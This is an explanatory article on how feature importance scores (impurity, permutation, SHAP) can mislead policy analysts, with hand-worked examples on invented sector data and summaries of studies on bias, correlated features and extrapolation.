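# When feature importance scores mislead policy

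## What an importance score is and how it becomes a claim about causes

In machine learning, an importance score is a number that measures how much one input variable, called a feature, matters to a predictive model or to its accuracy. If a model predicts apartment rents from location, bedrooms and bathrooms, an analyst can use the scores to rank those three features. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a methods paper for scholars of government, names three common scores. Impurity importance adds up the improvements that a feature brings inside decision trees. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model then predicts. SHAP values divide each prediction among the features. The three can produce different rankings on the same data.

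Policy analysts like these scores because modern prediction models are hard to interpret. A typical study collects data on regions, firms or sectors, trains a model to predict an outcome such as broadband take-up or accidents, ranks the features and reports the top few as "drivers". "Driver" can mean either a good predictor or a cause. A good predictor helps a government see where the outcome will be high, but a government that wants to change the outcome needs to know a cause, and an importance score computed from ordinary observational data does not identify one.

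### Models, trees and forests

A predictive model is a rule that takes the features of a case and returns a prediction of its outcome. An algorithm fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, and the analyst tests it on cases outside the training data. One common measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average over all cases of the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. If the model predicts 3 incidents for a sector that had 5, the squared difference for that sector is 4.

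The test on unseen cases matters because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training data, including chance patterns, and then predicts new cases badly. A score computed on a poor model is of little use, whatever the formula. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature of low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and advises checking accuracy on held-out data before computing any importances.

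The models in these studies are mostly built from decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives a small example that classifies irises by petal width. A petal at most 0.80 cm wide means the first species, one wider than that but at most 1.75 cm means the second, and anything wider means the third. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries the available features and cut points, keeps the cut that leaves the outcomes in the two resulting groups least mixed, and repeats the search inside each group. It chooses each cut without looking ahead to later ones, so if two features carry nearly the same information, a tiny difference in the data can determine which one the tree uses. The guide lists among the method's weaknesses that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

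A random forest reduces that instability by averaging many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. As scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains, it can also restrict every split to a random subset of the features so that the trees make different mistakes, some of which cancel. This restriction also affects importance scores, because when the subset leaves out a feature but contains a closely correlated one, the tree splits on the correlated feature instead.

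Gradient boosting instead builds small trees in sequence, training each one to correct the errors of the earlier trees. XGBoost and CatBoost are well-known implementations. Newer neural networks pre-trained on large collections of tables, such as TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2, now compete with boosting. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) still includes CatBoost as a strong baseline and notes that it performs well without tuning.

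### Correlation, proxies and confounders

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship. Features in social data are often correlated. For example, regions with high incomes also tend to have more graduates and faster internet. This is mostly harmless for prediction, since a model can use any of these features, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to know which of them matters.

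A proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome because it correlates with a cause. A confounder is a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even when the feature has no effect on the outcome.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, illustrate both in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business using rules they wrote themselves, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They then trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew and ranked the features by SHAP. Discounts, advertising spend and reported bugs were the top three.

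In the model, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. This was because the simulated customers who needed the product most used it more, so they both ran into and reported more bugs, and they also renewed more often. Need was a confounder missing from the data. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal slightly less likely. Advertising spend had no effect either. It was a proxy for two real causes of renewal, heavy use and a recent upgrade, because the business spent more on customers with either. Discounts had a small positive effect, but the model showed a negative one because the sales force gave the largest discounts to the least interested customers. The company therefore could not have learned what to do from any of the top three features. The model was still good for forecasting next year's revenue, which was its purpose in the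 example.

### The staffing example

The simulated business has eight observed features and many arrows between them. The smaller case below is easier to check by hand. Its data are invented and do not describe real sectors.

Take a set of economic sectors. X1 is how much AI each sector uses, X2 is the number of AI staff it employs, and Y is its recorded incidents, meaning AI-related harms or near harms that somebody noticed, reported and entered in a database. X1 and X2 are standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average sector. Their correlation is 0.9, as one might expect if sectors that use a lot of AI also employ a lot of people to run it. Incidents follow a simple rule:

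Y = X1 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to either feature. Once an analyst knows X1, X2 adds nothing to the prediction of Y.

Y has a variance of 2, one unit from X1 and one from the noise. Someone who predicted the average for every sector would therefore have a mean squared error of 2.00. No model can get below 1.00, because nobody can predict the noise. Three candidate models fall in between:

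| Model | Prediction for Y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | X1 | 1.00 |
| Half and half | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.05 |
| X2 alone | 0.9·X2 | 1.19 |

The half-and-half model's predictions are off by the noise plus half the difference between X1 and X2. That difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and halving it divides the variance by four, which gives an extra error of 0.05. For the model with X2 alone, the best guess at X1 is 0.9·X2, which leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance of X1 unexplained.

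An analyst's estimates from real data would differ from these figures. If everything follows a normal distribution and the test set contains 100 sectors, the measured gap between the first two models averages 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.045, so the half-and-half model would quite often look better. Plain correlations would not help much either, because incidents correlate at 0.71 with AI use and at 0.64 with AI staff.

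### Three meanings of "important"

Is the number of AI staff important in this example? It depends on which of three things the word is supposed to mean.

One is model use, meaning whether this particular formula depends on the feature. The model with X1 alone ignores staff numbers, the half-and-half model gives them the same weight as AI use, and the model with X2 alone depends only on them. The answer applies only to that formula and can change when the analyst retrains on slightly different data. Similarly, scikit-learn warns that permutation importance describes a feature's importance to one particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value.

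Another is added prediction, which is how much worse the best available predictions would become without the feature. Removing staff numbers would not make them any worse, since the lowest possible error is 1.00 with or without them. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, recommend testing this by deleting the column, retraining the model and comparing the errors, if there is enough computing time.

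But how much a feature adds to prediction depends on the baseline. Staff numbers are very useful compared with knowing nothing, cutting the error from 2.00 to 1.19. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), uses the example of a doctor with a set of blood markers. The doctor may want to know which markers are associated with a disease, or whether a given marker is still needed once all the others have been measured. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can answer more than one of these questions. They trained a random forest on public bike rental data, with 731 daily records and 12 features, and it explained 90% of the variance in rentals. Permutation importance and a leave-one-out score ranked that model's features differently, because the leave-one-out score counts only what a feature adds beyond the rest, while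 permutation importance can also count information that the feature shares with others.

A feature can even improve prediction while having no connection to the outcome. Suppose a thermometer drifts, and a second instrument records only the drift. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives a better estimate of the temperature, so including the drift reading improves the model. Statisticians call this suppression. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that it can distort importance scores in problems with as few as two features.

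The meaning of importance that matters for policy is causal effect, or what would happen to incidents if someone deliberately changed the number of AI staff. The staffing data cannot show this, even with unlimited sectors. Sectors that use more AI may hire more people to look after it, in which case a hiring freeze would change neither AI use nor incidents. Or hiring may come first, and new AI staff may find new places to use AI. Then one standard deviation more staff would raise AI use by 0.9 and, through it, incidents by 0.9. Or a generous technology budget may raise both staffing and AI use. The budget would then be a confounder, and a hiring freeze would again have no effect on incidents. All three explanations produce the same correlation of 0.9, the same rule for Y and the same table of errors.

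### What a score of zero means

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) clarifies these distinctions by defining what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant under each sense of importance, much as a classical statistical test begins by defining "no effect".

For model use, a feature scores zero if changing its value, with the other features held fixed, never changes the formula's output. For added prediction, let R\* be the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen family can reach with all the features, and let R\*₋ⱼ be the lowest without feature j. Feature j scores zero if R\*₋ⱼ − R\* = 0. The definition for causal effect uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x), which means that someone sets X to x instead of just observing that value. Feature X scores zero if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) is the same for every x.

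Even in a very small example, a feature's importance can be zero in one of these senses and not in another. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let the outcome be the average of the two. A model that computes this average uses both features, so neither has zero importance in the sense of being unused. But dropping either one loses no accuracy, so each adds nothing to prediction once the other is included. Dropping both would greatly reduce accuracy. The half-and-half staffing model is a noisier version of this case.

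Suppose X causes M and M causes Y, with no other links. Anyone who knows M can predict Y just as well without X, but changing X still changes Y. In the version of the staffing example where hiring leads to more AI use, an analyst who drops staff numbers as "unimportant" discards a policy option that works. People usually worry about the opposite mistake, which is acting on a high-scoring factor that has no effect, but a low score is no safer as a guide to what a policy would do.

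Whether a variable's added-prediction score is zero also depends on the family of models. Suppose Y is the square of X1, and X2 is a column that already contains that square. X2 holds no information beyond X1, but an analyst who allows only straight-line models needs X2 to predict Y exactly.

Raskutti and colleagues then built ten artificial data sets with 18 features each, 12 of them pure noise. For almost every method, they used the true formula instead of a fitted model, so that a badly trained model could not explain the disagreements. Impurity importance was an exception because it needs an actual tree. One data set resembles the staffing example, in that each feature that matters has a highly correlated proxy that does not matter itself. The proxies have zero importance under all three meanings, but they still correlate with the outcome. Ranking features by correlation therefore gave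 the proxies a lot of importance. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic decoy, gave them zero importance.

In another data set, the formula included both features of each correlated pair. Dropping one feature barely hurt the model's performance, because its partner supplied much of the same information. The leave-one-out scores of the real features were therefore about as low as those of the noise columns. A reader of that ranking could conclude that none of the real features matter, even though the formula consists entirely of them.

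In another data set, the six features were noisy measurements of hidden variables that caused the outcome. All six helped predict the outcome, but none had any causal effect on it.

These data sets were designed to make the definitions disagree, so they don't show how often real data would do the same, but the paper's one real tabular data set is not encouraging. It holds 300 molecular measurements on 461 tumour samples, and for the median measurement, the strongest correlation with another measurement is 0.72. A random forest could tell the two tumour types apart moderately well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet one of the twelve importance methods tested, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution across different combinations of the others, gave all 300 measurements exactly zero.

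If someone assigns a feature's values at random, as in a trial, the feature has zero association with the outcome exactly when it has zero causal effect on it. Most policy rankings are based on data collected without random assignment.

### One sentence, two claims

Suppose an analyst has figures on AI staff for every sector, and a dozen weakly related features, but no measure of AI use, which is harder to collect. The trained model ends up close to 0.9·X2. The importance ranking puts staff numbers far ahead of everything else, and the summary for ministers reads:

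"The number of AI staff is the most important driver of AI incidents, so governments should slow AI hiring in high-risk sectors."

The first half is defensible if "driver" means a good predictor, because the model relies on staff numbers and they do predict incidents. The second half needs "driver" to mean a cause, and nothing in the analysis supports that. Because the word stays the same, a reader is unlikely to notice that the claim has changed. If hiring merely follows AI use, sectors that take this advice will have as many AI systems and incidents as before, but fewer staff to manage them.

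A better score would not have helped. Parr and colleagues, who recommend deleting columns, trained a forest to predict New York rents from bedrooms, bathrooms, longitude and latitude. The default impurity ranking put bathrooms first, which they found implausible and rightly blamed on the impurity score. Under permutation importance, bathrooms dropped to last among the four real features. Yet they write in the same article's introduction that knowing the most predictive features of house prices "tells us which features people are willing to pay for". That is a causal claim about buyers, and it does not follow from the corrected ranking either. The model had no column for floor area, so the importance of the room counts may partly reflect floor area.

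Careful authors do distinguish predictive importance from causation. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), which describes fast machine-learning substitutes for the large models behind climate policy scenarios, uses SHAP to examine which inputs "drive" each model's predictions, and cautions that the values show associations, not causes. "Drive" is accurate there because the inputs do drive the predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) also states that importance is predictive and not causal. But it takes its approach from a medical study that used SHAP to find "modifiable risk factors", a purpose that is hard to reconcile with the caveat because a factor is only worth modifying if it is a cause.

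*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) happens to resemble the staffing example. Its test data come from known equations, and ordinary models gave substantial importance to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the outcome, energy. When the researchers retrained the models to follow a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, personnel disappeared from the explanation. Martin and Haufe argue that, in general, spotting and correcting such misleading scores takes causal knowledge about how the data arose, which the data alone do not contain.

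## Impurity importance and its biases

Impurity importance, also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, is the score that analysts who use random forests usually get by default. It takes almost no extra computation because the algorithm already measures the improvement from each cut when it grows a tree. This score ranked bathrooms first in the rent model of Parr and colleagues.

### Computing one split

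Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of cases are. If the outcome is a class, such as "incident" or "no incident", the usual measure is the Gini index:

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. The index is 0 if every case is in the same class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. If the outcome is a number, the usual measure is the variance.

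Take eight invented sectors. An office assigned the register numbers at random, so they have nothing to do with incidents.

| Sector | AI use | Register number | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 3 | 6 |
| B | high | 8 | 4 |
| C | high | 6 | 2 |
| D | high | 5 | 0 |
| E | low | 1 | 0 |
| F | low | 7 | 0 |
| G | low | 2 | 0 |
| H | low | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the model only has to predict whether a sector had any incident. Four of the eight sectors did, so the impurity of the whole table is 0.5. Cutting the table by AI use gives two groups of four sectors. Three of the four high-use sectors had an incident, so that group's impurity is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. One of the four low-use sectors did, which also gives 0.375. The cut lowers impurity by 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. When the groups differ in size, the algorithm weights each group's impurity by its share of the cases.

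If the model predicts the number of incidents, the calculation uses variances. The variance is 5 for the whole table, 5 for the high-use group and 3 for the low-use group. The average after the cut is 4, so the cut lowers impurity by 1.

A tree makes many such cuts, and a forest has many trees. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, give the standard score, which in slightly different notation is

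importance of feature j = (1/B) · Σ (nₜ/n) · Δₜ

Here B is the number of trees, and the sum runs over every split t, in any tree, that uses feature j. Δₜ is the decrease in impurity at that split, nₜ is the number of training cases that reach it, and n is the number of cases in the tree's sample. The weight nₜ/n makes a split near the top of a tree count for more than one near the bottom, because more cases reach it.

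### Features with many possible values

The register number can be cut in seven places, and one of these cuts lowers impurity more than a split on AI use does. A cut between 2 and 3 isolates sectors E and G, neither of which had an incident. That group has an impurity of 0, and the other six sectors, four of them with incidents, have an impurity of 0.444. The weighted average is 0.333, so the cut lowers impurity by 0.167, compared with 0.125 for AI use. A tree given both features would split on the register number first.

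This happens often. If the sectors are numbered at random, the four with incidents and the four without can fall in 70 equally likely orders, and in 46 of them the best cut on the register number beats 0.125. A random column with two values, each covering four sectors, beats it in 2 of the 70. Both columns are noise, but on average the best cut on the register number lowers impurity by 0.18 and the only cut on the two-valued column lowers it by 0.07, because the register number has more possible cuts to choose from.

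*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) is the standard demonstration of this bias. It used simulated data sets of 120 cases with a two-class outcome and five features. X1 was continuous, and X2 to X5 were categorical, with the number of categories rising from 2 to 20. In the null case, no feature was related to the outcome, so an unbiased score should be about the same for all five. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories.

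Impurity importance tends to favor features with many categories because there are more ways to split them. An algorithm that may group categories freely has one way to divide two categories, seven ways to divide four, and 524,287 ways to divide twenty. It keeps the best split it finds, much like a researcher who runs hundreds of tests and reports the most impressive result.

They then made X2, the feature with two categories, the only informative one. Strobl and colleagues' 2006 working paper gives the probability of the outcome as 0.3 in one category of X2 and 0.7 in the other. Despite this strong effect, impurity importance failed to pick out X2. X2's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been pure noise.

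Zhou and Hooker found that, with 1,000 cases and a numerical outcome, the score ranked the two-valued feature first on average only when its effect exceeded about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise.

Policy data sets routinely mix yes-or-no variables (does the sector have a regulator?) with continuous ones (revenue, headcount), and the score is biased against the yes-or-no variables, which are often the ones that governments control. Strobl and colleagues expect no such distortion when all features are continuous or all have the same number of categories. Zhou and Hooker's reanalysis of Boston house prices, where nearly all the features are continuous, is consistent with this. The default score agreed with the corrected ones on the top two features, though a column of random numbers still outranked several real features.

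### Credit for fitting noise

Even the two-valued noise column had an average score of 0.07, although the correct score was zero. This happens because the algorithm computes each decrease in impurity on the same training cases it used to choose the cut. A cut can never increase the weighted impurity on those cases, so every use of a feature raises its score or leaves it unchanged.

These small amounts add up in deep trees. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, consider a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, on data in which all the features are noise. The features' scores then add up to the entire variance of the outcome. For the more usual mix of real and noisy features, they proved that the expected total credit to noise is at most a constant times

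d · log(np) / m

where d is the depth of the tree, n the number of cases, p the number of features and m the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf. The leaf size matters most in practice. If m is 1, the bound is no protection at all, and if m is around the square root of n, they expect noise to receive very little.

The default settings in scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* are at the bad end of this range, with no limit on tree depth and leaves that may contain a single case. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, points out that a forest's immunity to overfitting covers its predictions but not its default importance score. Averaging over many trees does not cancel the errors in the scores because a decrease in impurity is never negative.

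Loecher's example is a model that predicts survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, which is just a row number. Impurity importance ranked the ID third of the four features. Shuffling the IDs before training did not change this, so the ranking cannot reflect some hidden order in the passenger list. In a version on a university blog, HWR Berlin's *Variable Importance in Random Forests*, the ID ranked second.

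The blog post also examines one tree that split the third-class passengers by passenger ID at its second level. The split separated five people with low IDs, three of whom survived, from the other 491. It lowered the impurity only from 0.184 to 0.183 (the post uses p(1 − p), half the Gini index), whereas splitting by sex would have lowered it to 0.159. Each split in the forest could use only two of the four features, so sex was presumably not available for this one.

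scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* repeats the exercise with two random columns, one with a different value for nearly every passenger and one with only three values. The forest classified 100% of its training passengers correctly and 81.4% of new ones. Impurity importance placed the many-valued random column among the most important features. The three-valued one scored much lower, but still above zero. When the developers instead shuffled each column on held-out passengers, sex and ticket class came out on top and both random columns scored close to zero.

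The problem also occurs in larger data sets. Zhou and Hooker trained a forest on 5,000 US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and added a column of random numbers. The default importance score ranked that column third of 14 features. It also placed a real column, the number of people each record represents in the population, in the top three, but that column came last under each of the three corrected scores they tried.

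### Correlated features

The staffing example has neither of these problems, because both features are continuous and it can include any number of sectors. The features, AI use and AI staff, have a correlation of 0.9, and incidents equal AI use plus noise.

A feature's importance score depends on which feature the trees split on first. With unlimited data, a tree that first splits on AI use as finely as it can gives AI use a score of 1.00 and staff numbers 0, because AI use alone explains all the variance in incidents. If the tree exhausts staff numbers first, they score 0.81 and AI use gets the remaining 0.19. Both trees end up making the same predictions, despite their different importance scores.

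A forest falls between these extremes. If it considers both features at every split, it will usually split first on AI use, because a cut at the average removes 0.64 of the variance, compared with 0.52 for staff numbers. But if each split can use only one randomly chosen feature, as is common with two features, about half of the trees must split first on staff numbers. Staff numbers then receive a large share of the credit, so the random restriction that makes a forest more accurate also gives more credit to proxies such as staff numbers.

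Splitting importance among correlated features can also push a feature down the ranking. Suppose one feature would score 1.0 on its own and an unrelated feature would score 0.7. If the data also includes an exact copy of the first, a forest that picks between the two copies at random gives each about 0.5, and the unrelated feature ranks first. An analyst who includes four measures of income and one of broadband prices may conclude that prices matter most, only because the importance of income was split across four columns.

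When the algorithm considers every feature at every split and two features are nearly identical, most of the importance goes to whichever one it uses in the early splits, rather than being divided between them. A retrained model may use the other one instead.

### Repairs and what they leave

Strobl and colleagues recommend a method called cforest, which changes how trees choose their cuts. It tests each feature for a statistical association with the outcome, taking the number of categories into account. It picks the feature with the smallest p-value and only then looks for the best place to cut, so a twenty-category feature gains no advantage from its extra cuts. In their simulations, cforest reliably found X2, but only when each tree trained on a subsample drawn without replacement. The usual resampling with replacement repeats some cases and omits others, which exaggerates chance associations,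 especially in features with few cases per category. A larger data set does not fix this. Cforest was also slow, taking about 5 to 8 seconds on a genetics data set with 876 cases, compared with about a quarter of a second for the ordinary forest.

Other repairs keep the ordinary forest and change the scoring. Each tree's resample leaves out roughly a third of the cases, known as its out-of-bag cases, and these can serve as a test set. For classes, Zhou and Hooker replace the Gini index with

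G′ = 1 − Σ pₖ · p′ₖ

where pₖ is the class share among the training cases in a group and p′ₖ the share among the held-out cases. In the table of eight sectors, the register number gets a score of 0.167 on the training data. Now suppose half of the sectors in a large held-out sample had incidents, whatever their register number. The impurity of the whole sample is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the group with low numbers and 0.5 in the group with high numbers, so the decrease is exactly zero. In any one sample the result would land a little above or below, and Zhou and Hooker prove that the average is zero for a feature with no relationship to the outcome in any part of the data. For numerical outcomes the held-out decrease alone overcorrects, so they add it to the training decrease.

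They compared four scores on simulated data with 1,000 cases, one weakly informative two-valued feature and nine noise features. This table gives the informative feature's average rank over 100 repetitions, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

| Method | Numerical outcome, depth 3 | Numerical outcome, depth 10 | Two classes, depth 3 | Two classes, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default impurity importance | 3.71 | 10.00 | 4.10 | 10.00 |
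| Held-out scoring | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 1.69 |
| cforest | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| Correction in the R package ranger | 1.54 | 2.46 | 1.64 | 1.93 |

In the deeper trees, the default score ranked the only informative feature last every time. The ranger correction is one of a family of methods that use shuffled copies of the features to estimate how much of each feature's score comes from bias.

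Li and colleagues show that a feature's impurity importance equals the covariance, over the training cases, between the outcome and the feature's contribution to the tree's predictions. Their score computes the same covariance on the out-of-bag cases instead. It often separated real from noisy features 5% to 10% better than scores in several popular packages. Zhou and Hooker object that the score reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

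MDI+, introduced by Agarwal and colleagues in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), uses the fact that a tree is a kind of linear regression with one column for each split. According to *Local MDI+* (2025), the method adds the raw feature as another column, includes the out-of-bag cases, and fits a regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. To score a feature, it sets all columns that do not involve that feature to their averages and measures how well the model still predicts the outcome. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) notes that the framework gives the ordinary impurity score when applied to an ordinary forest without these additions. The out-of-bag cases and the penalty reduce the credit given to noise, which many-valued features and deep trees otherwise inflate.

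None of this solves the problem of correlated features. A split at the average staff number separates sectors whose incidents differ by about 1.4 on average, and new sectors will show the same difference. Held-out scoring doesn't remove a proxy's credit, because that credit holds up on new data. Zhou and Hooker's proof requires that the feature have no relationship to the outcome within any region the tree might create, and staff numbers don't meet that condition. Li and colleagues assume that noise features are independent of the relevant ones and name this as a limitation. In MDI+, the division of credit depends partly on the penalty, since a ridge penalty tends to spread weight over correlated columns and a lasso penalty tends to pick one of them.

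### What software reports by default in 2026

These corrections have been available for years, but scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library, still stores the uncorrected impurity importance in every trained forest as feature_importances_. Its own Titanic page includes warnings about both the training-data problem and the bias towards many-valued features. The ensemble sections of *Version 1.9* (2026), the notes for the June release, and *Version 1.10* (2026), the development notes as of November, list no change to this.

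The 1.10 notes include a change that could make the bias worse. Forests will be able to split on categories directly, with up to 255 per feature in random forests. Previously, users had to convert categories to numbers or to separate yes-or-no columns. The option is off by default at first and becomes the default in version 1.13 for columns that the data already mark as categorical. A tree that can group categories freely has more ways to split a feature with many categories, as in the simulations by Strobl and colleagues.

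In boosting libraries, "importance" may not mean a total decrease in impurity at all. In LightGBM, as of version 4.1.0, the default is the number of times the model splits on a feature. Strobl and colleagues found that this kind of count also favoured features with many categories. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for version 0.80 gives two defaults for what a user might take to be the same measure. The get_score function counts splits, while the feature_importances_ property, according to a copy of the library's documentation on the data-sharing site OpenML, reports "gain", the average improvement per split. A feature that the model uses once to great effect can rank above one it uses a hundred times with moderate effect when ranked by gain, but ranks below it by split count. A published chart labelled "XGBoost feature importance" could show either measure, and readers can't tell which unless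 the analyst names the setting.

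## Permutation importance when features are correlated

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature worsens a model's predictions. Analysts often use it to avoid the biases of impurity importance, and it works with any model because it needs only the predictions. But its scores become hard to interpret when features are correlated.

### The algorithm

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the score in 2001 for random forests, which compute it on each tree's out-of-bag cases. The same steps work for any model:

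1. Measure the trained model's error on a set of cases, preferably ones outside the training data.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered data, without retraining it, and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results, since any single shuffle is partly luck.
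5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

As a formula,

score of feature j = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where f is the model, xᵢ holds the features of case i, xᵢ′ is the same case with feature j shuffled, and L is the error on one case, such as the squared difference.

Some analysts, including Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after permutation by the original error instead of subtracting. The ratio can be enormous for a very accurate model, because its original error is close to zero. Altmann got very large ratios for linear models for this reason in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a teaching chapter from Munich.

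### Three models of the same sectors

We can work out the scores for the staffing example by hand if we assume squared error and unlimited data. AI use (X1) and AI staff (X2) have a correlation of 0.9, and incidents equal X1 plus noise. Shuffling AI use gives X1′, which still has mean 0 and variance 1 but is no longer related to staff numbers or incidents.

The model that predicts with X1 alone has an error of 1.00, all of it noise. After X1 is shuffled, the model is off by X1 − X1′ + noise. These three terms are unrelated, so their variances add up to 3, and the score for AI use is 3 − 1 = 2. The model ignores staff numbers, so shuffling them changes nothing and they score 0.

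The half-and-half model has an error of 1.05 before any shuffling. After the analyst shuffles AI use, the model is off by (X1 − 0.5·X2) − 0.5·X1′ + noise. The part in brackets has variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.35, the shuffled part adds 0.25 and the noise adds 1, so the error rises to 1.60 and AI use scores 1.60 − 1.05 = 0.55. After the analyst shuffles staff numbers, the model is off by 0.5·X1 − 0.5·X2′ + noise, which has variance 1.50, so staff numbers score 0.45.

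The model that uses only staff numbers (X2) has an error of 1.19. Shuffling staff numbers raises the error to 1 + 0.81 + 1 = 2.81, so staff numbers score 2.81 − 1.19 = 1.62. AI use scores 0 because the model doesn't use it.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) gives a formula that covers all linear models. If βⱼ is the weight on feature j, the score is

2·βⱼ·Cov(Y, Xⱼ) − 2·βⱼ·Σ βₖ·Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ)

where Cov is the covariance and the sum runs over the other features. For AI use in the half-and-half model, this is 2 × 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

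| Model | Error | Score for AI use | Score for AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Half and half | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| X2 alone | 1.19 | 0 | 1.62 |

A minister who saw the top row would conclude that AI use is all that matters and staffing is irrelevant. The middle row suggests a package that covers AI use and hiring about equally, and the bottom row suggests a hiring freeze. All three rows describe the same sectors, and on a small test set chance can decide which model looks best, and so which advice the minister gets.

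The scores are also not shares of a total. In the top row, the score for AI use equals the entire variance of incidents, and the error after shuffling (3.00) is larger than the error from predicting the average for every sector (2.00). This happens because the model still relies fully on AI use after shuffling, even though the figures now belong to other sectors.

### Predictions for cases that do not exist

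Shuffling staff numbers gives some sectors with heavy AI use almost no AI staff. If both features are normally distributed, they differ by more than two standard deviations in only about 8 real sectors in a million, but in 16% of sectors after shuffling. The model then has to extrapolate, which means predicting for cases unlike any in its training data. These predictions still count toward the importance score, although nobody has checked them, because almost none of these sectors exist.

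Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The 2021 journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, adds S. Zhou as a third author.

Extrapolation does not affect the table above, because a linear formula continues in a straight line beyond the data. Forests and neural networks are less predictable there. Hooker and Mentch ran an experiment much like the staffing example. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, x2 had no effect, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended only on x1 where there were data, but on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high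 and the other low.

Shuffling staff numbers can give a sector with heavy AI use very few staff, a combination that no training sector has. Each tree therefore groups it mostly with heavy-use, high-staff sectors or with low-use, low-staff ones, depending on which feature the tree happened to split on. Trees that group it with the low-use sectors predict few incidents, which lowers the forest's average prediction. The error rises, and staff numbers get a positive score despite having no effect on incidents. For neural networks trained on different samples, predictions varied far more where there were no training data than where there were, and this variation also raised the scores.

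Hooker and Mentch's main experiment had ten features, 2,000 cases and a known linear rule. Features x1 to x5 all had a coefficient of 1, and x9 had 1.2. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them in the correct order. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, and frequently above x9. The linear models kept the correct order. In a variant, they lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that these two should have ranked below x3 to x5. In small samples, even a modest correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than those three. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

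They also trained a random forest on real data, hourly bike rentals with 14 features. Temperature looked important under the usual permutation score, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. An analyst who kept only the top few features might have chosen temperature over the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

Permutation importance can mislead even for ordinary regression. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data. It explained about 92% of the variance in house values on test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the model's squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, ZN's score fell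 to about 0.72, and highway access and the property tax rate replaced it as the top features. The scores for a random forest changed much less.

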